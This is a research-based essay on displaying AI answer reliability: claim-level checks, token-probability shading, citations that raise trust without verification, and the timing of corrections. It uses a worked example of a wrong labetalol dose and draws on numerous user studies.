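All the confidence labels that Warren and colleagues tested covered a whole answer. One of their interviewees instead wanted the doubtful parts in bold, with a request to fact-check them. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) left whole-answer scores out of its comparison because programmers in an earlier study had found them hard to interpret and unhelpful for finding errors. One mark is enough for an answer that makes a single claim, such as a film's release date, but not for the labetalol answer, which makes ten.

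### Splitting an answer into claims

Marking single claims depends on a program that splits the text correctly. A common method is to have a language model break each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each make one point. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) uses the example "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950". A program could list that he studied architecture, that he moved to Paris and that the move was in 1950, but miss that he studied before he moved.

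Small omissions can also change a claim. According to the drug reference, some patients need up to 2,400 mg of labetalol a day. If the program drops "a day", the checker may compare the source with a claim about a single dose.

A program that checks each claim separately would miss contradictions between claims. Claim 7 gives a maximum of 2,400 mg a day, but the upper dose in claim 8 is 2,000 mg twice a day, which adds up to 4,000 mg. A program that compared the claims with each other could find this conflict without a drug reference.

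Readers also mark text in units of different sizes. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used AI daily to highlight anything doubtful in three long answers. The participants highlighted single words, sentences, whole passages and links between sentences. One person asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968.

### Why a mark on a word may say little about truth

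A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) defines a token's output probability as its probability given all the tokens before it:

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The model already computes these probabilities as it writes, so using them to mark individual words takes little extra computation. But they measure how predictable the wording was. The model could have called the maintenance dose "usual", "typical", "normal" or "standard". If it gives each word a probability of 25%, whichever it writes will look 75% uncertain, although all four are fine. It might then give the wrong dose a probability of 95% and write it. A display based on these numbers would shade "usual" as uncertain and leave the wrong dose unshaded.

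Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested such marks with 30 programmers. Each completed three short tasks, starting from flawed code written by a 2022 AI model. The code had no highlights in one task, highlights on the least probable tokens in another, and highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to change in the third. To identify the tokens likely to be changed, the researchers had recorded which ones other programmers changed when correcting the same code.

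In one task, the code added an unwanted "0" to every result. The highlights based on corrections marked only that "0", while the low-probability highlights marked words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were all correct.

Participants changed 65% of the tokens in the correction-based highlights, but only 26% of those in the low-probability highlights. They took an average of 8.6 minutes per task with correction-based highlights, 9.6 with low-probability highlights and 9.3 with no highlights. The proportion of tests their code passed did not differ significantly, so the low-probability highlights did no better than no highlights on either measure. The correction-based highlights had an unfair advantage, since they came from people who had worked on the same tasks.

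Mei and colleagues later made better use of the same signals. They trained a statistical model on 7,059 words, sentences and passages, each labelled as supported or not, to estimate factual support from the signals. This estimate is still a prediction, so it should not be shown with the same mark as a completed check.

### An experiment with all three scales

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which was right on four and wrong on four. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search the web.

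The wording of the answers was the same for everyone, but four groups of 48 saw different information about uncertainty:

- **Control:** none.
- **Output:** a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer.
- **Relation:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with the model's uncertainty about each.
- **Token:** red shading on words, darker where the probability was lower.

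| | Control | Output | Relation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

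None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a perfect judge would have agreed with it 50% of the time. All the groups agreed more often than that. Shading individual words increased agreement with both right and wrong answers and didn't help people tell them apart. The group that saw shaded words agreed with 88.6% of right answers and 57.3% of wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% in the control group.

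According to *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), designers expect low-confidence highlighting to reduce trust, so higher agreement is surprising. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer are predictable, so the few with dark highlighting may make the rest look safe.

Groups that agreed more did not necessarily check less, since a person can check an answer and then accept it. The token group agreed more but did not click or search significantly less. Checking was lower in the relation group, where twelve people did none, compared with five in the output group and four in the token group. The relation group did not agree more, however. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources.

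Less checking is not always bad. The relation group searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second figure is close to the control group's overall search rate, so most of the searches the relation group skipped may have been unnecessary. But the relation group did not answer more questions correctly, and searching helps only if people can understand what they find. One participant reported searching carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

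The experiment compared three complete designs, so it cannot isolate the effect of how much text each mark covers. The token display used probabilities, while the other two used the model's self-evaluation. The designs also looked very different, since one used a bar, one a diagram and one shaded text. None of the scores came from comparing a claim with a source. The results are a good reason to avoid shading words by probability, but they do not show that marking a single word as checked would fail.

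### Highlighting what a source supports

Marks on words or phrases can also show the result of a check. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 104 employees of a technology company. Participants saw a question about Beyoncé's films, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and an answer that was about half wrong. The researchers had written the answer and scored each part against the paragraph by hand. Six displays showed the scores on either words or phrases, by colouring every part on a scale from red to green, colouring only the low-scoring parts, or adding numbers.

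More people preferred marks on phrases (53%) than on words (27%). The rating for ease of checking rose from 4.29 to 4.74 out of 7 when every phrase was coloured, and to 4.88 when only the weak words were, but the differences between the six displays were not significant.

All six displays raised trust in the AI that wrote the answer, from 2.63 to between 3.21 and 3.62. The increase came from the 87 people who had already doubted the answer. Trust fell among the 17 who had first rated it as accurate, which is encouraging because the marks apparently alerted them to errors they had missed, but 17 is a small group. The study also didn't measure whether people found more errors, so the benefit to judgment is not well established. The 2025 paper by Do and colleagues added a replication with different scenarios, and participants again liked coloured phrases best, so that preference is fairly well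 established.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the question. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to make them believe wrong ones.

A company could instead remove the claims that fail. Do and Geyer tested this with 148 people, either deleting doubtful content or making it vaguer. People trusted the answers more with either method than with highlighting, and rated their quality about as highly. Some of that extra trust was deserved, because the new text contained fewer errors. But deleting claim 8 would leave the patient without a maintenance dose, and she might not notice. If the checker was wrong, a correct claim would disappear. It is safer to replace the dose with the source's figure and show the change.

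### Evidence beside each claim

Readers also need a way to examine a marked claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, an experiment by Irons and colleagues, AI explanations raised trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. The experiment also measured speed and accuracy. The passages for each fact were the three paragraphs that best matched its words.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
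|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted, when about 70% were right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the supporting information, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The explanation group missed many more of the wrong facts, but the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, so those in the explanation group gave little sign of noticing that they had missed more.

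An exploratory analysis also compared claims of different sizes. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the full article judged more accurately than those given an explanation, who also accepted far more of what they saw. One correct "main finding" combined a fall in nest predation from 53% to 22% with a 130% rise in chicks per hen. A single tick or cross for such an entry covers several numbers, any of which could be wrong. The analysis tentatively supports splitting these entries and showing a passage for each part.

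The U-Lens experiment by Mei and colleagues also suggests that smaller targets help. Eighteen people checked AI-written background material before handing it to an imaginary teammate, and they could make only five checks per text. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other version, U-Lens, marked doubtful words, sentences, passages and relationships, ranked them, and explained what might be wrong with each.

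With sentence labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on material without errors. With U-Lens, they used 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Several said U-Lens revealed the separate points to check within one sentence, such as the city, the firm and the number of firms in a sentence about someone's legal work. People judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with sentence labels, but the difference was not significant, so finding a suspicious claim was apparently easier than deciding whether it was true.

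The ranking and explanations may account for much of the gain. Some people paid less attention to everything U-Lens had not marked, and one said they would never check an unmarked sentence for errors.

### Ten claims and one honest summary

The labetalol answer looks very different at each scale:

| Scale | What the patient might see | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | "Mostly verified" | The wrong maintenance dose shares a mark with the correct starting dose |
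| Claims | 1–6 supported, 7 partly supported, 8 contradicted, 9 and 10 not checked yet | Ten marks to read |
| Words, marked by check result | "1,000–2,000 mg" in red | An unchecked claim has no particular word to mark |
| Words, marked by probability | "usual" shaded, the wrong dose clear | The shading does not reflect the source |

Claims are the best main unit here. Inside claim 8, the display can also highlight the figure, because "twice daily" matches the source.

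A patient with ten marks may still want a summary. "Mostly verified" seems reasonable, and several calculations would justify it:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Supported claims out of all claims | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Supported claims out of those with a finished check | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| The same, with half credit for claim 7 | 6.5 of 8, or 81% |
| Claims that the source does not contradict, out of all claims | 9 of 10, or 90% |

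The percentage of supported claims also depends on how the program splits the answer. It falls from 60% to 50% if the program treats the three side effects as one claim, and rises to 64% if the program splits claim 7 into its supported and unsupported halves. Adding ten easy, correct statements about blood pressure would raise it to 80%, even though the answer would still contain the dangerous dose.

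None of these percentages helps a patient who is about to take the maintenance dose, because she is acting on one claim and the source contradicts it. Someone who only wants to know the side effects is relying on three claims, all supported. For a question about dosage, the relevant claims are 2, 7 and 8. One is supported, one is partly supported and one is contradicted, so "Mostly verified" would be wrong even as a count.

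An answer with ten ticked claims may still contain a false one. If each supported claim has a 95% chance of being true, as with the hypothetical checker, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A "verified" badge on the whole answer would therefore be a stronger claim than the ten separate marks.

A company could label each answer by its worst claim, so that one contradiction makes the whole answer "contradicted". This protects the patient, but it would also put that label on many useful answers. If sources contradict 4.1% of claims, as in Google's summaries, and contradictions occur independently, 34% of ten-claim answers and 72% of thirty-claim answers would contain at least one contradicted claim.

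The summary is better if it names the contradicted claim first and then says how many of the other claims are in each state, so that all ten are accounted for: "The maintenance dose contradicts the drug reference, which gives 200–400 mg twice daily. Of the other nine claims, six are supported, one is partly supported and two are not checked yet." If several claims are contradicted, those that could do the most harm should come first. The summary should link to each claim it mentions, so that the patient can go straight to the dose.

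## Showing citations without implying that they were checked

If the labetalol answer had no ticks or warnings, only a small linked number after each claim, the number after the wrong maintenance dose would look the same as the one after the correct starting dose. Both would link to the same drug reference. A citation shows where a reader could look, but not whether a person or program has compared the source with the claim.

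Readers have some reason to take a citation as a sign that the claim was checked. A pharmacist who cites a drug reference has usually read the entry, but a program can add a link without comparing the claim with the source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, uses the term "verification signifier" for language that suggests authority without showing the evidence, such as a mention of an agency's "official notice". A link to the notice is more useful because readers can inspect it. But if they never open the link, it only makes the claim look checked, just as the phrase does.

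### What links do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether links raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one per answer or five. The system searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results as citations. For 87 of the 197 people in the citation groups, it instead showed links from other people's questions.

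Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five could be due to chance.

The paper reports that trust rose even when the links were random. Its regression implies a rise of about 0.39 points for relevant links and 0.13 for random ones, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. The rise for relevant links is better established, but those links were only search results that the system added after writing the answer, and nobody had checked that the pages supported the answer.

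In March and April 2024, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral ran a much larger experiment, described in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. The wording of each answer was the same for everyone, so differences between groups came from what the researchers added. People rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table compares three additions with the plain AI answer.

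| Addition | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| A general explanation of Google's AI search | −0.011 (not significant) | +0.011 (not significant) |

Links made no explicit promise, yet they raised trust by a little, less than a tenth of a point, and the rise was significant for only three of the nine questions. The explanation, which told people that Google backs its AI answers with "high-quality web results", had no measurable effect.

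Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust whether or not they are valid. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with an invalid reference, which was not a significant difference. However, they replaced only one link in each of these answers, with a broken link in five cases and a link to an irrelevant page in two. The result shows that people did not notice or did not mind one bad link, but not that they would trust an answer equally if all its references were invented. Ding and colleagues came closer to testing this with random links, which raised trust less than relevant links did.

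Neither experiment measured whether people trusted correct answers more than incorrect ones. Ding and colleagues did not report which answers were correct, and everyone in Li and Aral's experiment read the same text. Some extra trust in answers with citations would be reasonable if correct answers had citations more often than incorrect ones.

### Colours that reported a search

The highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment resembled status marks. They told people that green meant Google had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and that orange meant it had found either content likely to be different or nothing relevant. Li and Aral call this "uncertainty highlighting", but the colours described search results, and orange combined "contradicted" with "no evidence found".

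Some answers had both green and orange highlighting, and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If each version appeared on about half of the answers, the published averages suggest that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while both colours together left it almost unchanged. Green highlighting may therefore have offset most of the effect of orange. According to the paper, however, highlighting lowered trust even when it also showed high certainty.

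Lower trust may have been justified, because the researchers used orange to highlight claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. But people gave one rating to the whole answer, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange sentence or everything around it. The group that saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each page than the group with plain answers, perhaps because some people looked at the colours instead of reading closely.

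### How often the source fails to support the claim

Xu and colleagues collected Google's AI summaries in March and April 2026 and found that about one in nine claims lacked support. The summaries averaged about thirteen claims each. If failures were independent, only 22% of summaries with thirteen claims would be fully supported, and 31% of those with ten.

In fact, 41.9% of the summaries had full support. Short summaries explain part of the gap, but failures also seem to cluster within the same summaries. In 2.7% of summaries, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has reason to check the others in the same answer.

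The 11% figure is probably too high. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, and a single unread page could make several claims fail. If those pages supported every failed claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed only because the cited page had changed by the time the researchers saved it.

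Results were much worse for long medical questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions, averaging 44 words each, to Google (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations, plus or minus about 12 points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

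For health topics, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims, but in only 74 summaries, from popular searches that were often just a few words long. The two studies also used different AI judges. Agnoli and colleagues' judge was stricter than people were, and their estimate corrects for this. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the summary backed it. That is an easier test than readers would expect, since a number beside a sentence implies that the cited page supports that sentence. A company therefore can't apply a support rate from one audit to its own citations.

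Some citations fail because the link is wrong. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, but the tools still invented links, cited copies instead of the original articles, and often guessed when they could not find the answer. Newer tools may do much better. The test measured whether the tools could identify a source, not whether they could accurately report what it contains.

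### A supported answer can still be a poor one

Agnoli and colleagues also compared the summaries with checklists that doctors had written for each question. The share of supported statements in a summary was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations scored 39.2%. In this sample, citations were not evidence of a better answer, although people tend to trust answers with citations more.

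The researchers suggest several reasons. The cited pages may be out of date, or the model may rely mostly on what it learned in training. It may also write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, as the system in Ding and colleagues' experiment did. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

The scoring may be another reason. Of the accuracy points that summaries lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors. Checking citations can't find what an answer leaves out. An answer could match the drug reference in every sentence about labetalol's doses but never mention asthma, and the patient with asthma would still be at risk.

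The summaries also had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where readers may need them most, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. The difference was smaller among shorter questions.

### How often people open the sources

Surveys suggest that many people do not regularly check AI answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and a 2025 EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content.

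Logged behaviour gives a lower figure, at least for individual answers. Ding and colleagues recorded that people hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, in 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). This may overstate checking, because a web address reveals little about the page's contents and some of the mouse movements may have been accidental.

In the same data, 42% of the people who had citations checked at least one, but those who did checked only about 23% of their answers. Surveys and logs can therefore both be right, because someone can honestly say that they check AI citations and still leave most of them unchecked.

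People check much more when judging the answer is their task and the evidence is close at hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people to accept or reject an AI model's verdicts on claims. Participants could click to reveal two evidence passages beside each verdict, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three never opened any. According to the study, Kim and colleagues (2025) had explored whether explanations and links to evidence reduce overreliance, but few experiments had put the evidence itself within easy reach.

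A patient at home is probably more like the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because she wants an answer and hasn't been asked to grade it. Agnoli and colleagues cite 2025 Pew Research Center research as evidence that people rarely compare Google's AI summaries with their sources. But a patient about to take a drug has more at stake than someone paid two dollars to ask a chatbot ten questions.

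Expressing doubt in an answer may encourage people to open its sources. In a 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people clicked "View Source" for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The study had only six participants, so the idea needs a larger test.

### Whether checking lowers trust

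In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers assigned the citations at random but let people choose whether to check them, so the result does not establish that checking lowered trust. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, which would fit the researchers' theory that people monitor what they do not trust. A difficult or surprising question could also have made people both more likely to check and less trusting of the answer.

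After checking a random link, people did not rate the next few answers lower, which suggests that discovering bad links did not cause the distrust. However, they saw only the link's address, so they may not have recognised that it was irrelevant.

A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, which McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes for Penn State University, varied the opportunity to check. The researchers told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One false answer, for example, was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The chatbot's style was either more or less conversational, and there were four verification options:

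- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before continuing

People found false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, which nearly half of participants did when they had the option.

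This is better evidence that checking can change people's minds, particularly if trust also fell among those who had to click. The same problem remains for people who chose to click, since they may have been more doubtful to begin with. McVerry does not give separate results for the two buttons. Every answer was also false, so lower trust was always correct, and the experiment can't show whether people would keep trusting a true answer after checking it.

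The buttons also showed people whether evidence supported the answer, whereas someone who follows a link has to find the relevant passage and judge it for themselves.

### A link, a passage or a separate result

A designer can attach a bare link to each claim, quote the relevant passage beside it, or show separately whether the system found a source and whether the passage supports the claim. Suppose the labetalol answer also links claim 9, about the painkiller, to a page that no checker has yet compared with it. The designs would then look like this:

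| Claim | Bare link | Quoted passage | Separate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, correct starting dose | Link | The source's 100 mg twice daily | Source found; passage supports the claim |
| 7, maximum dose and how to split it | Link | The source's 2,400 mg maximum | Source found; passage supports the maximum only |
| 8, wrong maintenance dose | Link | The source's 200–400 mg twice daily | Source found; passage contradicts the claim |
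| 9, safe with the painkiller | Link | None selected yet | Source found; not compared with the claim |

With bare links, all four claims look equally well supported. This is still the usual design. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on AI systems that cite evidence, found that 62% of the studies it reviewed placed citations in the text. Adding more links is unlikely to help readers much. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one citation, but they still had to judge each source themselves.

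A quoted passage makes the wrong maintenance dose easy to spot because the two figures appear side by side. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues also judged facts faster with retrieved passages than with the full article, which the researchers treated as equivalent to a link in an AI search engine. Real links are probably worse, because users also have to decide whether to open them, which people in the experiment did not have to do.

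Quotations can mislead too. A genuine quotation may support only part of a claim, as in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, and a patient who sees a medical guideline quoted may not notice that the quotation doesn't support the rest. A short quotation can also omit a condition stated elsewhere on the page, such as an age limit. The display should therefore link to the quoted passage in the source, so that the patient can read the surrounding text.

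Readers who are shown a passage must still compare it with the claim themselves. At 33 seconds per claim, the average with passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment, checking ten claims would take five and a half minutes, and few patients would spend that long on a short answer. With separate results, a program can do the first comparison and direct the reader to the claims that need attention. Separate results also distinguish invented sources from real ones that don't support the claim, which look the same behind a bare link. Testing only whether a source exists would catch the invented links in the Tow Center's study but miss the advice to keep the child awake, which came with real pages that did not contain it.

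None of these studies tested showing separate results for finding a source and for comparing it with the claim. Readers may take a green tick beside "source found" as approval of the claim, just as many took the browser padlock as approval of the site. The system should therefore add only a plain link when it finds a source, and reserve ticks and warnings for the result of comparing the passage with the claim.

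For labetalol, the display could put "The drug reference gives this dose" beside claim 2 and "The drug reference gives a different dose: 200–400 mg twice daily" beside claim 8, with the passage underneath each. The link for claim 9 could read "Possible source, not yet compared with this claim". The passage can stay hidden until the reader clicks if the claim is about a film release date or a recipe, but it should be visible from the start for doses, because most people will not click.

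An AI explanation of why the source supports the claim should not replace the passage. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, explanations led people to accept far more wrong facts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found no such increase in overreliance, and its participants often used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The studies differed in other ways, so the passages may not account for the whole difference. Still, it is safer to show the passage beside any explanation.

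## Showing a check that is still running, and correcting the answer afterwards

The patient may finish reading about labetalol before the check finishes on claim 9, that the drug is safe to take with a common painkiller. By marking the claim "pending", the company promises her a result. The result helps her only if she is still there to see it and hasn't yet acted on the answer.

While a check runs, the company can hold the answer back, show it with a pending mark, or show it unmarked and correct any errors later. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a pending label in an AI chat. Villavicencio and colleagues, for example, prepared their answers and uncertainty displays in advance, so nothing changed while people read. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the timing of fact-checks and from Community Notes, which volunteers on X write and rate.

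### One false claim and a 20-second check

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the maintenance dose of labetalol and the answer gives the wrong dose. The check takes 20 seconds, and 60% of readers leave within 20 seconds of seeing the answer.

| Policy | Leave before the correction | Still there for the correction | What the delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer | 0 | 1,000, if everyone waits | 20 seconds each, or 5.6 hours in total |
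| Show it as pending | 600, who could see that the check had not finished | 400 | Up to 20 seconds for readers who wait for the result |
| Show it unmarked, correct it later | 600, with no sign of a check | 400 | No waiting, but 400 people must replace a dose they have already read |

The table makes every policy look better than it would be in practice. If 100 people give up waiting for the held answer, they leave with nothing and may find a worse answer elsewhere. The pending mark protects the 600 who leave early only if it changes what they do. If a third of them ask a pharmacist, the other 400 still rely on the wrong dose. With an unmarked answer, if half of the 400 who stay miss the correction because they have already read past the dose, 800 people in total leave with the wrong dose. Readers can also overlook a change from "pending" to "contradicted", but the pending mark gave them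 a reason to look again.

A company doesn't know in advance which claims are false, so it would have to hold true ones as well. If the check takes T seconds, a share f of claims is false, and a share L of readers would leave before the check ends, then:

waiting time per reader protected = T / (f × L)

If 4.1% of claims are false, which is the rate of contradicted or disputed claims in Google's summaries, and 60% of readers would leave before seeing a correction, a 20-second hold makes readers wait a combined 20 / (0.041 × 0.6), or about 813 seconds, for each reader it protects. That wait of nearly 14 minutes is reasonable for preventing a fivefold overdose, but not for correcting a film's release date. If a pharmacist needs two hours for the check and everyone would otherwise have left, the combined wait is about 49 hours for each reader protected, and few people would stay for the two hours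 anyway.

The company could also hold back only part of the answer, showing the side effects at once and writing "Checking the maintenance dose" where the figure will go. Many chatbots display text as the model writes it, so a checker could start on the early claims while the model is still writing the later ones. Readers would then wait less time than the full check takes.

### Why late fact-checks did best in one experiment

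Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, found that a correction may work better after reading, though the table is based on the assumption that timing makes no difference. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. A "true" or "false" tag appeared just before each headline, alongside it or just after the rating, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

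Tags shown after headlines reduced misjudgments by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside them by 8.6%. Tags shown before headlines reduced misjudgments by 5.7% in one experiment and increased them by 6.6% in the other.

The researchers think that late tags worked as feedback. People had already judged the headline and then found out whether they were right. Surprise helps memory, both when a confident answer turns out wrong and when an unsure guess turns out right. Someone who sees "false" first may not bother to think about the headline at all.

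Much of the advantage of late tags came from true headlines. Late tags also lowered belief in false headlines about 50% more than tags shown alongside the headlines, but that difference could be due to chance. Telling readers that a pending claim has passed its check may therefore be as useful as telling them that one has failed.

In the experiments, nobody could leave before the tag arrived. If only 40% of readers stay to see a late tag, a 25.3% improvement among them averages about 10% across all readers, barely more than the 8.6% from a tag that everyone sees. At these rates, late tags do better only if at least 34% of readers stay. Brashier and colleagues also warn that people who scroll without judging what they read may benefit less, because they have formed no firm opinion for the tag to correct. A patient who takes the drug tonight needs accurate information now more than she needs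 to remember it next week.

A similar study also did not find the advantage of late warnings. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) analysed responses from 418 Americans who completed two surveys, two weeks apart, in early 2019. Participants saw twelve true headlines and three invented ones, and a warning appeared before, under or after each invented headline. Warnings shown before or with the headline lowered belief at first. Two weeks later, belief had risen again, and late warnings had no clear advantage. On average, people judged 1.36 of the three invented headlines to be true, although the researchers had told them that all three were made up.

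The longer gap may explain the different result. Another possible reason is that Grady and colleagues never tagged anything as true, so late tags could not help people remember the true headlines. Their study also had no group without warnings, so it can't show whether the warnings still helped after two weeks.

### What remains after a correction

People often go on using a false claim in their reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, describe two explanations. The first is that people want a complete account of an event. If a football club says that a player's suspension had nothing to do with a failed drug test but gives no other reason, people still use the drug test to explain it. The second is that people keep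 both the claim and the correction in memory, but the claim comes back easily because it is familiar, while remembering that it was false takes more effort.

Under both explanations, replacing a wrong dose should work better than only crossing it out. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them, and work best when they give a detailed reason. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) found that after a correction, belief in false headlines drifted back towards its original level but stayed lower than belief in uncorrected ones. Corrections that gave both the false and the true details lasted best.

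An older experiment suggests that repeating a false claim can be risky. The Institute for PR summarises *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005), in which adults aged 18–25 and 71–86 read statements about health and medicine. Each statement stayed on screen for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false" for a second and a half. Some statements appeared once and others three times.

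After 30 minutes, repetition had helped the older adults remember which claims were false. But after three days, the more often they had seen a claim marked false, the more likely they were to remember it as true. A second experiment was closer to a late correction, because people saw the verdict only the last time they saw a claim. In this experiment, repetition made memory worse in both age groups, and the older adults tended to misremember claims as true. A patient who rereads an unmarked dose several times before the check ends is in a similar position.

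Later research gives less reason to worry. In three experiments with 1,156 people, Prike and colleagues tested whether a correction could make people believe a false claim they had never seen before. They found no such effect, either immediately or after a week, except that the evidence was mixed when they chose stories that made people sceptical of the correction. They also cite several earlier studies as evidence that repeating a claim in order to correct it seldom strengthens belief in it.

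None of the three experiments repeated the 2005 test on older adults. Participants in the first were 43 on average and read news reports, not short statements with a verdict after each. The finding about older adults may therefore still hold, and many people who take drugs for high blood pressure are old. Hiding the wrong dose would still be a mistake, because the user may have written it down. A sensible compromise is to put the right figure first and mention the wrong one once: "The usual maintenance dose is 200–400 mg twice daily. An earlier version of this answer gave 1,000–2,000 mg, which is wrong."

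### How long Community Notes take

X shows posts unmarked and adds corrections later, since ordinary readers see only "Helpful" notes. An early version of the study reported by the University of Giessen, covering posts from October 2022 to June 2024, found that the median time from a post to a visible note was 18.1 hours. On average, posts that received notes had collected half the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours after 6.25 hours.

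In the first hour after a note appeared, reposts were 38.6% lower than they would otherwise have been, and in the twelfth hour they were 68.2% lower. Notes also had a larger effect when they appeared sooner. Those that appeared four to eight hours after the post reduced subsequent reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for those that took 20 to 24 hours.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* that notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life. If the notes would have worked equally well from the start, the delay eliminated about three-quarters of their benefit.

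Most notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million notes from the program's first four years, to January 2025, and found that 87.7% remained in "Needs More Ratings" and 8.3% became "Helpful". Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% received a helpful one. Some of the hidden notes were no loss, because they were poor or argued that the post needed no note. Delays can also be worst when people most need information. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that during two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of a sample of widely seen false claims received a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

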